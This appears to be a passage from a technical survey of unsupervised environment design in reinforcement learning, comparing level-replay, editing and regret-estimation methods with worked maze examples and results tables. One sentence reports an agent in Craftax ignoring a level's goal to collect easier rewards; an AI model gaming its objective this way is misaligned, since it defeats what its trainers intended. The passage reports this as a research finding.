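The first part ranks levels by score, with the highest-scoring level at rank 1. The temperature β sets how strongly the top ranks dominate. The second part depends on staleness, the current episode number c minus the episode C_i in which the agent last played level i. The weight ρ sets how much staleness counts.

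Suppose the buffer holds four mazes, with β and ρ both 0.3:

| | Score | Episodes since last played | Probability from rank | Probability from staleness | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Maze 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Maze 3 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Maze 4 | 0.1 | 140 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 90 for maze 1 would give the same probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the rank-based probabilities would be much more even, at 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12.

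Maze 4 gets 22% of the replays despite its low score because that score is 140 episodes old, and the mouse may now be able to solve a maze that it couldn't solve then. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes the same combination of score and staleness.

With these settings, the top-ranked maze would get about 61% of replays even in a buffer of 4,000 mazes. Its score therefore has to fall as the mouse learns it, or most replays would keep going to that maze. Jiang and colleagues list this drop in score as a requirement for any scoring function.

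*Prioritized Level Replay* tested its method, PLR, on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were then tested on unseen ones. On average, PLR's test returns were 28% higher than those from uniform sampling of the same levels, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games. The gain appeared only when the sampling rule used both scores and staleness. In a separate test with obstructed mazes, PLR gradually moved to harder levels, although it had no information about their difficulty. An agent that used PLR on 6,000 of these mazes did better on test levels than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion.

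Replay could also help the mouse learn from rare mazes. If the generator puts the cheese outside the corner once in 10,000 mazes, domain randomization trains on each such maze only once. PLR can replay the same maze many times, provided that the generator produces it and it scores high.

### Why would training on less data help?

The original PLR updates the policy on every level the agent plays, including new random ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* introduces robust PLR, which updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new level so that the trainer can score it. Robust PLR also uses scores that estimate regret more directly.

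A small example adapted from that paper shows how the random levels can do harm. Suppose there are two special mazes and a huge number of ordinary ones, and the mouse can't tell which it is in. It has four policies:

| | Special maze 1 | Special maze 2 | Any ordinary maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret choice is to toss a coin between A and B, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5. Suppose half the training levels come from an adversary that picks the two special mazes equally often, and the other half are random and therefore almost always ordinary. On this mixture, A averages 0.25 and C averages 0.3, so the mouse prefers C and D. If it tosses a coin between those two, its regret is 0.7 in both special mazes. The adversary has no better levels to pick, so this is an equilibrium. Without the random half,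 A would average 0.5 and C would still average 0.3, so the mouse would go back to A and B.

The paper also proves a limit on the agent's worst-case regret. Suppose a fraction p of the training levels comes from a curator that maximizes regret, the rest are random, and returns span a range of R. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is at most 2R(1 − p) above the lowest possible. If returns run from 0 to 1 and p is 0.95, the excess is at most 0.1. At p = 0.5, the replay rate in the paper's own experiments, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. If the policy learns only from the curator's levels, p is 1, the excess is zero, and the agent has a minimax regret policy.

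That result assumes a curator that knows the agent's true regret in every possible level and always picks a level where regret is highest. The real trainer has only estimates, and its buffer in the maze experiments holds only 4,000 levels, a tiny fraction of the possible mazes. A mouse could have a regret of nearly 1 in a maze that the generator never drew, and training would not reveal it. The staleness term also breaks the assumption, because it makes the trainer replay some levels with little regret.

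### The 2021 maze and racing results

The robust PLR experiments used the same kinds of mazes and racetracks as the PAIRED studies. The maze agents trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls, and the racing agents for 5 million steps on generated tracks. There were 10 training runs per method. One further method, REPAIRED, combines PAIRED's adversary with replay. The average returns on 8 kinds of test maze and the 20 Formula 1 tracks were:

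| | Mazes | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR beat PLR with only half as many policy updates. When it trained for twice as long in the mazes to match PLR's number of updates, its average rose to 0.7. On the racetracks, it also beat an earlier specialized agent that scored 477 after training for more than 400 times as many steps, although the 477 comes from a single training run.

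The advantage in mazes depended on the number of walls. With up to 50 walls, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after 500 million steps, with only small differences between them. Random mazes with that many walls already have enough structure for the agent to learn what it needs. The paper uses 25 walls for its main results because the methods' results differ more in that setting.

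### Editing one maze

A random generator rarely produces a complex maze, and it never builds on earlier mazes that worked. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues proposed ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) to fix this in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022).

One maze might go through ACCEL as follows, if the scores were accurate estimates of regret:

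1. The generator produces an empty room with the cheese in the far corner. The untrained mouse gets there in about half its tries, so the room scores 0.5 and enters the buffer. The policy doesn't change.
2. The trainer later replays the room, and this time the policy learns from it. The mouse now succeeds nine times in ten, and the score falls to 0.1.
3. ACCEL copies the room and adds a few walls at random, some of which happen to block the direct route.
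4. The mouse plays the edited room without learning from it and succeeds four times in ten, for a score of 0.6.
5. The edited room enters the buffer. The original stays until levels with better scores push it out.

The trainer can then replay and edit the new maze, so walls accumulate as long as they make it harder for the mouse. If an edit seals off the cheese, the regret is zero, and the trainer would not save that maze if it scored regret accurately.

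ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret. A single edit often breaks this assumption. For example, a wall across the only path makes a level unsolvable, so its regret drops from nearly 1 to 0. Such an edit wastes one evaluation but does no other harm, because ACCEL scores every edited level before the agent trains on it.

### What did ACCEL achieve?

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with robust PLR and other methods after equal numbers of policy updates. In the ordinary mazes, after 5 training runs of 20,000 updates each, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the test mazes and robust PLR's solved just under 80% (both figures average the middle half of the results). The researchers then tested the same agents in mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any used in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of these, robust PLR's solved 25%, and the other methods' agents failed.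 The successful agents had learned, roughly, to follow the wall on their left.

ACCEL's lead was larger for a simulated two-legged walker on rough terrain. When eight parameters controlled the terrain, ACCEL reached about 75% of the highest expected return, almost three times as much as robust PLR. Parker-Holder and colleagues also used a version with five parameters, in which the agents never saw stairs during training. After 50,000 updates and 10 runs per method, the success rates were:

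| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme levels | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ALP-GMM is an older method that also adapts the terrain to the agent's recent performance. The extreme levels combine high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. ACCEL's buffer came to hold more and more of these levels, but its agent still failed on most new ones.

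An earlier system called POET produced similarly difficult terrain by evolving a population of walkers along with their levels. POET trains each walker for one level, whereas ACCEL trains a single agent for all of them. ACCEL also needed far fewer simulation steps, although the paper gives two different figures, under 0.05% and under 0.5% of POET's total.

Part of ACCEL's advantage came from starting with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, while robust PLR drew from the full range of random levels. Adding edits to robust PLR without changing its starting levels improved performance, but starting with simple levels mattered more for the walker. Developers can only do this when they know what a simple level looks like. In hide-and-seek, for instance, a level that is easy for the agent may need a complicated layout.

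### How the ranking changed

Later comparisons don't rank the methods consistently. PLR clearly beat ACCEL in the larger mazes that Mead and colleagues tested, even though editing was expected to help most in large design spaces.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) cites two benchmark papers that tested domain randomization. The method was competitive in simple environments in JaxUED, a 2024 reimplementation, but fell behind in more complex ones in Kinetix, a 2025 set of physics tasks.

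Monette and colleagues also observe that methods which select high-scoring levels tend to work best when the agent trains on some random levels too. The robust PLR theorem supports the opposite, training only on selected levels. Both can be right, because the theorem only describes the policy at equilibrium, and random levels may help the agent learn basic skills long before then.

### Does this kind of training converge?

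An agent and an adversary can keep improving against each other without ever reaching equilibrium. At the fork described earlier, the equilibrium was for the mouse to go left 60% of the time and for the adversary to put the cheese on the left 40% of the time. Suppose the mouse starts by going left 80% of the time, and each side repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that helps it most. The adversary puts the cheese on the right more often, the mouse responds by going right more often, the adversary shifts the cheese back to the left, and so on. If both adjust at the same time with a step size of 0.1, one cycle takes about 42 rounds and leaves them 60% further from equilibrium than they started.

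Monette and colleagues point out that the PAIRED proof assumes the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, whereas training gradually changes a neural network's weights. The minimax theorem need not hold when the choices are weights, and if the adversary is also a network, there is little theory about where training will end up.

Their solution is to make the adversary much simpler. In their method, NCC, the adversary is just a list y of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. After each round, it changes these by the rule

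y ← projection of [y + η(s + α∇H(y))]

Here, s is the list of the levels' current scores and η is the step size. The term α∇H(y) pushes the probabilities to be more even by rewarding their entropy, H(y). The projection then finds the nearest list of probabilities that adds up to 1.

Suppose three mazes each have a probability of 0.333 and their scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, the scores change the probabilities to 0.423, 0.363 and 0.333, which add up to 1.12. The projection subtracts 0.04 from each, which leaves 0.383, 0.323 and 0.293. The entropy term has no effect in the first round because the probabilities start equal. In later rounds, it keeps the first maze's probability from reaching 1.

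If the policy stopped changing, the probabilities would settle into the same exponential form as in ADD, the diffusion method, with ω equal to 1/α. With the α of 0.05 that Monette and colleagues list for their mazes, a maze with 0.1 more regret than another would end up about seven times as likely.

The entropy term also makes convergence possible. For any fixed policy, it gives the adversary's objective a single peak, which small steps will reach. At the fork, an α of 0.1 makes the mouse and the adversary spiral inward instead of outward. The mouse ends up going left about 63% of the time, with a worst regret of 0.376. This is slightly above the minimum of 0.36 because the adversary is no longer purely maximizing regret.

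### What Monette and colleagues prove

Their theorem states that, at some point in training, NCC will produce a policy that is almost stationary. This means that no small change to the network's weights would noticeably improve its result against the adversary's best response. The main conditions are:

- The set of levels is finite and never changes, and episode lengths and rewards are bounded.
- The agent's network is smooth, and its policy gives every action at least some minimum probability.
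- The adversary gives every level at least some minimum probability, and α is above zero.
- The agent's steps are much smaller than the adversary's, so that the adversary can keep up.
- The score is regret or negative return, and the trainer can estimate it without bias.

For regret, the last condition means that the trainer has to know the best achievable return in each level.

This goes further than the earlier theorems, which only describe what happens if training reaches an equilibrium. But a stationary policy can still be bad. Suppose the mouse almost never reaches the cheese in some long maze, and no small change to its weights makes success much more likely. Its policy can then be almost stationary even though its regret in that maze is close to 1. The theorem also doesn't identify which policy from training is the good one, and it may not be the last one.

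The theorem also doesn't give a practical estimate of training time. The number of rounds grows with the cube of a constant that measures how quickly the objective's gradient can change. For episodes of 128 steps, a minimum action probability of 1% and modest values for the other parameters, this constant is about 6 million according to the formula.

### Theory and practice in NCC

In practice, Monette and colleagues use a version of NCC that departs from nearly all of these conditions. It usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training, and it uses a more sophisticated learning algorithm than the one in the proof. They made these changes because the version that matches the theory performed worse.

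They compared NCC with PLR, domain randomization and sampling for learnability, with 10 training runs per method. A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves it, so learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. The theorem doesn't cover learnability, because a policy with a higher return doesn't always have a lower learnability score.

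In ordinary mazes with 60 walls, where a shortest-path calculation gives the true regret, NCC improved on the earlier methods. On the hardest solvable mazes for each agent, NCC with true regret did much better than every other method. The largest improvement in average success came in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid-world tasks with varying rules, but only when NCC used learnability. The settings for that environment also list an α of 0, so the theorem wouldn't apply even with a different score. In the survival game Craftax, NCC with a generalized form of learnability beat PLR but did about as well as a simpler method that used the same score.

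These results give some support to minimax regret as an objective when the trainer can calculate regret exactly. They are weaker evidence for the convergence theorem, because the successful versions of NCC don't meet the theorem's conditions.

### The cost of scoring levels

Domain randomization trains the policy on every step the agent takes. The other methods use some steps only to find out which levels are worth training on. If episodes have similar lengths, robust PLR with a replay rate of 0.5 uses half its steps for scoring alone. ACCEL scores an edited level after each replay, so at least half its steps don't train the policy, even if it never generates a new level.

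This affects how to read the ACCEL results, which compare agents after equal numbers of updates. In the mazes, 20,000 updates took about 350 million steps, though PAIRED's figures came from about 30,000 updates in 250 million steps. For the walker, 30,000 updates took between 1 and 2 billion steps depending on the method, with ACCEL at the top of that range at 2.07 billion. The comparison with robust PLR is fairer than the one with domain randomization, since ACCEL and robust PLR often used similar numbers of steps.

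Running times include computation that step counts leave out, such as training a second agent. In the robust PLR experiments, 250 million maze steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 hours with the PLR methods and 160 hours with the PAIRED methods. Domain randomization could therefore have trained for about 600 million steps in the time the PLR methods took.

The differences were mostly smaller in the experiments by Monette and colleagues, whose software runs on graphics processors. The average time per training run was:

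| | XLand-Minigrid | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| PLR | 2 h 48 min | 3 h 25 min |
| NCC with estimated regret | 2 h 53 min | 4 h 13 min |
| NCC with learnability | 3 h 32 min | 5 h 35 min |
| Sampling for learnability | 9 h 17 min | 4 h 29 min |

PLR replayed levels 95% of the time in XLand-Minigrid, so it spent little time on new ones. Sampling for learnability drew 40,000 candidate levels at a time there, compared with 4,000 in Craftax, which probably explains most of its longer running time.

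## How is regret estimated when the best possible return is unknown?

Regret is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's return. A trainer can estimate the agent's return by letting it play the level a few times. The best achievable return is that of an optimal policy, which training is meant to find. Most methods therefore rank levels with a **regret estimator**, a score the trainer can compute without knowing the best achievable return.

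### Solvers and antagonists

In the mouse's maze, a shortest-path algorithm gives the best achievable return exactly, so the only error in the regret estimate comes from measuring the mouse's own return. If the mouse reaches the cheese half the time, its success rate over ten tries will typically be off by about 0.16. Few other simulators have a solver that can compute the best return quickly.

PAIRED uses the return of its second agent, the antagonist, in place of the optimum:

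antagonist gap = V(π_B; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π_B is the antagonist's policy. The antagonist can't beat the optimum on average, so a gap in expected returns is never larger than the true regret. It underestimates the regret by the amount that the antagonist's expected return falls short of the optimum. Mead and colleagues found that this matters in mazes where the agent has to fetch a key to open a locked door. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the agent, so if the agent has never learned to use a key, the antagonist probably hasn't either, and the generator then gets no reward for such mazes. PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. Training a second agent and a generator is also slow, taking about 23.5 hours per run compared with 7 for PLR.

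### Positive value loss

The other common estimators use something that the learning algorithm already produces. Alongside the policy, it trains a **value function** v(s), which predicts the return that the agent will collect from situation s onward. After each step, the trainer can compute how far events departed from the prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γv(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

This is the reward at step t plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. **Positive value loss** (PVL) combines these errors over an episode of T steps:

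PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k)

The inner sum measures how much better the rest of the episode went than the value function predicted at step t. The constant λ, often 0.95, gives less weight to later errors. PVL replaces negative sums with zero and averages the results.

Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese half the time, and the value function predicts 0.5 until the episode ends. With λ at 1 and no discounting, a successful try scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a failed try scores 0. The average PVL is therefore 0.25, while the true regret is 0.5.

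*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proposed PVL as a regret estimator but describes it as highly biased, because it compares the agent with its own current policy. If the mouse always takes a 50-move route to cheese that is 10 moves away, the value function will learn to predict that route's return exactly. PVL is then zero, although the mouse's regret is 0.039.

According to the same paper, the original PLR score, which also counts results worse than predicted, may help train the value function quickly but can push the agent toward policies whose returns vary a lot.

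### Maximum Monte Carlo

**Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) compares the value function with the best return that the agent has ever had in the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − v(s_t))

If the mouse with the 50-move route once happened to find the 10-move route, R_max is 0.991. At the start of the episode, R_max minus the predicted return is 0.991 − 0.952 = 0.039, which is the true regret. Averaging over the whole episode lowers the score to about 0.015, because the predicted return rises as the mouse gets closer to the cheese.

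MaxMC can also be too high. *TRACED* (2025), which proposes another regret approximation, describes R_max as an undiscounted return. By that definition, a mouse that always takes the shortest route to cheese 100 moves away still gets a MaxMC score of about 0.05, because the value function includes the discount and R_max doesn't. In levels that involve chance, R_max may come from a lucky episode that no policy could repeat reliably. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that errors in PVL and MaxMC can direct training away from useful tasks and toward ones where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

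### A maze that the mouse has never solved

Suppose the cheese is 10 moves away in the top-right corner, but the mouse always runs to the top-left corner. The best achievable return is 0.991 and the mouse gets 0, so its regret is 0.991. R_max is 0 because the mouse has never reached the cheese here.

If the value function correctly predicts failure, MaxMC is 0 − 0 = 0, the same score as a maze with sealed-off cheese. If the value function wrongly predicts 0.9, perhaps because the mouse usually succeeds in mazes that look similar, MaxMC is −0.9. The trainer would then rank this maze below the impossible one.

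If the mouse wanders off course and reaches the cheese just once, on move 50, R_max rises to 0.952. If the value function still predicts about 0, MaxMC is then about 0.95, close to the true regret. But a mouse that succeeds only once in 100 tries on average needs 69 tries to have an even chance of at least one success. PLR scores a new level after a brief trial and discards low-scoring levels when the buffer is full, so it may drop the maze long before the mouse has had that many tries.

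PVL is no better here. Every attempt fails, so none goes better than an accurate value function predicts, and the score is 0.

### Do the scores track regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested PVL and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulator they built in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting walls. The robot's observations include the direction of the goal and the distance to nearby obstacles, but not the whole map.

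They took the best agent from their PLR training runs and had it play randomly generated levels. They kept 2,500 of these levels, 250 in each of ten groups by success rate, ranging from levels the agent nearly always failed to levels it nearly always solved. The agent then played every level again, and they compared the average scores with the success rates.

In a solvable level where the agent either succeeds or fails, regret is roughly one minus the success rate. A good estimator should therefore fall as success rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, the score that Rutherford and colleagues prefer, which is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. However, PVL varied so much that it also gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered.

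Rutherford and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value functions are to blame, since the robot can't tell from its sensors exactly which level it is in. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose many levels look alike and the value function predicts 0.8 in all of them, with success worth 1 and the same simplifications as before. For a level that the robot solves with probability p, the average PVL is then p × (1 − 0.8):

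| Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC, after at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

PVL ranks these levels in exactly the wrong order, and MaxMC doesn't distinguish between them.

The correlation test used one trained agent in one simulator, and it measured success rates instead of exact regret. But the levels in the replay buffers point the same way. Averaged over training, with three runs per method, they were:

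| Method and score | Average success rate | Median success rate | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The agents could already solve most of the levels that PLR and ACCEL saved. The low learnability in PLR's buffers also implies that its agent almost never solved most of the remaining levels, some of which were impossible.

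PVL can also stay high when levels have low learnability. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, found this when they studied PLR in the most complex configuration of the Kinetix physics tasks, where the agent's success rate was also low. The value function also got worse at predicting which outcomes would be better than others. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learned to predict returns improved both these predictions and the agent's performance. These changes also helped ACCEL and sampling for learnability. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that bad predictions caused the original failure, but their results fit the suspicion that an estimator is unreliable when its value function predicts poorly.

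### Learnability

**Learnability** is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level. Here p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. The score comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed in two simple settings that choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

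The next table compares it with the other scores. Success is worth 1 regardless of speed, and the value function correctly predicts p until the episode ends.

| Maze | p | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese reachable, mouse always fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
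| Mouse succeeds nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

With a perfect value function of this kind, PVL equals learnability, and MaxMC equals the true regret in every maze that the mouse has solved at least once. Learnability has the practical advantage of not needing a value function, since the trainer only has to count successes.

None of the three scores detects the solvable maze where the mouse always fails. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection to learnability, which gives a score of zero to feasible settings that the agent can't yet handle.

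### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built a training method around the score, called **Sampling for Learnability** (SFL). With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy in each for 2,000 steps, without training on them.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 highest scorers.
3. Train for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels, half from this list and half newly generated.
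4. Discard the list and start again.

In the JaxNav experiments, the agent trained only on the 100 levels that were kept. The extra episodes in step 1 took little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. They would take much longer with a slow simulator.

Rutherford and colleagues wanted to compare agents' robustness without relying on a few hand-designed mazes. They generated 10,000 random solvable levels and had each agent play every level ten times. Each agent then replayed the fraction of levels on which it had done worst, such as the worst 1%. They counted only the replays, because levels where the agent had merely been unlucky the first time would have made it look worse than it was. The average success rate on this worst fraction is a version of **conditional value at risk**, which financial analysts use to measure losses in bad years.

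In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels, for a wide range of shares of levels counted as worst. With four robots, it also beat the other methods. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and SFL was ahead only on the worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL beat PLR and domain randomization.

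The test resembles minimax regret, since the solvable levels with the lowest success rates have the highest regret. But it can only find weaknesses that appear in a random sample. If the cheese lies outside the corner in one maze out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 mazes has a 37% chance of containing no such maze. Even if the sample contained one, complete failure there would lower the average success rate over the worst 1% by at most 0.01.

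Rutherford and colleagues ran several further experiments to separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the method. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both PLR and ACCEL. They also tried a rule that treated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, so part of the benefit comes from excluding levels that the agent always or never solves.

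Rutherford and colleagues' most informative comparison used what they called perfect regret, which was SFL with 1 − p as the score, restricted to levels known to be solvable. It was the only method to match SFL in JaxNav both on the worst levels and on a hand-designed test set. Without the restriction, the same score did poorly because it favored impossible levels. They conclude that the theory behind regret is sound and the problem is the approximations.

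### Maximized negative advantage

Mead and colleagues, who developed the level generator DEGen, kept regret as the objective and tried to estimate it better. They argue that PVL is poorly suited to hard levels because it is high when the agent does better than predicted, and in a hard level the agent will usually do worse. MaxMC needs at least one good episode, which is also unlikely in the hardest levels.

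Their score, **maximized negative advantage** (MNA), uses the most promising position that the agent reached. Suppose the mouse picks up a key, and the value function then predicts a return of 0.8. If the environment involves no chance, another policy could repeat the same moves and continue from there, so the best achievable return is at least 0.8. More generally, the rewards up to any point plus the predicted return from that point give a lower limit on the optimum, provided that the predictions are accurate. With discounting, the highest such limit over the next n steps is

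v_max = max over j from 0 to n of [r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(j−1) r_{t+j−1} + γ^j v(s_{t+j})]

For j = 0, the expression is just v(s_t). The regret estimate for step t subtracts what the agent did over the full n steps:

G_t^(n) = v_max − [r_t + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n v(s_{t+n})]

MNA takes a weighted average of these estimates over different values of n and then averages the result over all steps in the episode. The estimate relies heavily on the value function when n is small and gets noisier as n grows.

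Suppose the predicted return is 0.3 at the start and 0.8 after the mouse picks up the key, but the mouse never finds the door. Ignoring discounting and looking ahead to the end of the episode, MNA's estimate at the start is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. PVL adds 0 for the same step because the episode ended worse than predicted. If the predicted return had stayed at 0.3 until the failure, MNA's estimate would have been 0.3. MNA therefore adds most when an agent gets partway through a task and then fails.

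An overconfident value function could give impossible levels a high score, so MNA is set to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. This protects training from impossible levels, but it also gives a score of zero to the solvable maze where the mouse always fails.

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in ordinary mazes, in mazes with a key and in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto storage squares. They trained eight agents per method and tested them on hand-designed levels. The average success rates were:

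| | Mazes | Mazes with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

MNA made the largest difference in the mazes with a key. With PVL, PLR's agents did far worse there than agents trained on random mazes, so using a bad regret estimator can be worse than using none. When Mead and colleagues trained DEGen's generator to maximize PVL or MaxMC, the agents also did no better than with domain randomization, and usually did worse.

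The Sokoban results are less favorable to MNA, which tied with MaxMC under PLR and lost badly under ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the others are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when a large share of the solvable levels is already difficult, because a score that favors hard levels is then less useful. The difficulty of the levels probably also explains why SFL failed. If an agent solves almost nothing, almost every level has a learnability of zero, which leaves SFL little to choose from. All the methods also used settings from the maze experiments, which may have suited some of them better than others.

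### Regret or learnability?

The main argument for regret is its worst-case guarantee at equilibrium. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that their own robustness result doesn't require a perfect adversary, since the bound weakens only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the maximum.

Learnability has no comparable guarantee. Consider a mouse that always solves mazes with cheese in the corner and always fails the others. Its learnability is zero in every maze, so an adversary that maximizes learnability would gain nothing by moving the cheese, and the mouse could keep failing the other mazes. The problem remains if the mouse acts slightly randomly. If it solves 95% of corner mazes and 2% of the others, their learnability is about 0.05 and 0.02, so the adversary would still choose the corner. The regrets are about 0.05 and 0.98, so an adversary that maximizes regret would move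 the cheese.

Defenders of learnability can reply that nobody trains on true regret outside simple simulators. PVL, MaxMC and MNA are also zero when the mouse always fails, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them in the case where it matters most. MaxMC would give the off-corner mazes a positive score after one lucky success, but only with a reasonable value function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had trouble with an estimator in a keys-and-chests task, which a later section describes.

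A level with high regret may also teach the agent little. A mouse that solves a maze 2% of the time needs about 50 tries for each success, and the failures give it no reward to learn from. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall even with exact regret if the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve further.

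In the later paper *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use learnability in the survival game Craftax, citing the findings in *No Regrets* as their reason. They also found that success rates can be misleading. Their agent sometimes ignored a level's goal and collected easier rewards, which made the level look too hard. They had to add a large bonus for reaching the goal to make the scores meaningful.

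Learnability can also be high when the agent fails by chance rather than from lack of skill. Suppose a gate on the only path to the cheese opens at random in half of all episodes. A perfect mouse succeeds half the time and has zero regret, but the level's learnability stays at the maximum of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit SFL to deterministic environments with a clear distinction between success and failure.

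The experiments don't settle whether regret or learnability is the better objective. Perfect regret matched SFL in JaxNav, which suggests that regret is a reasonable choice when a solver is available. Without a solver, learnability has a better record than PVL or MaxMC in the environments that Rutherford and colleagues tested, but it did worse than MNA in the mazes with a key and worse than MaxMC in Sokoban. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet studied how training on learnability affects goal misgeneralization.

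## What happens when some regret cannot be removed?

Training can stall even if the trainer calculates regret exactly. Suppose the mouse is back at the fork, where it can try only one branch and can't see the cheese, but the cheese is now worth 1 on either side. The cheese is on the left in maze L and on the right in maze R, and the two mazes look identical from the start. If the mouse goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in maze L and p in maze R. The worst regret is lowest when p is 0.5, which makes the regret 0.5 in both mazes. This is **irreducible regret**, which no single policy can remove because the mouse can't tell which maze it is in.

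Suppose there is also a maze V, which the mouse can recognize because it sees the cheese from the start. The mouse could have zero regret there, but it still fails 40% of the time. An adversary that maximizes regret gets 0.5 from L or R and only 0.4 from V, so it has no reason to use V, and the mouse never practices there. If the adversary picks L and R equally often, its choices and the mouse's policy form an equilibrium.

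The minimax regret objective also ranks a mouse that always reaches the cheese in V no higher than one that fails there half the time, if both guess evenly at the fork. No policy has a worst-case regret below 0.5, so every policy that guesses evenly at the fork and has a regret of at most 0.5 in V is a minimax regret policy.

Levels that look alike don't always cause irreducible regret. If the cheese were on the left in both L and R, a mouse that went left would have zero regret even if it didn't know which maze it was in. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the general condition that regret is irreducible only if no single action is optimal in all the situations the agent might be in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to add a term for irreducible regret when they extended their analysis of goal misgeneralization to agents that can't see the whole level.

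### Regret stagnation

Beukman and colleagues call this problem **regret stagnation**. Their example combines ordinary mazes with T-mazes, which are forks with a hidden goal. In a T-maze, the reward is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that chooses each side half the time averages 0 and has a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes, the reward is at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore prefers T-mazes even to ordinary mazes that the agent always fails. An agent that can't solve any ordinary maze can still have a minimax regret policy.

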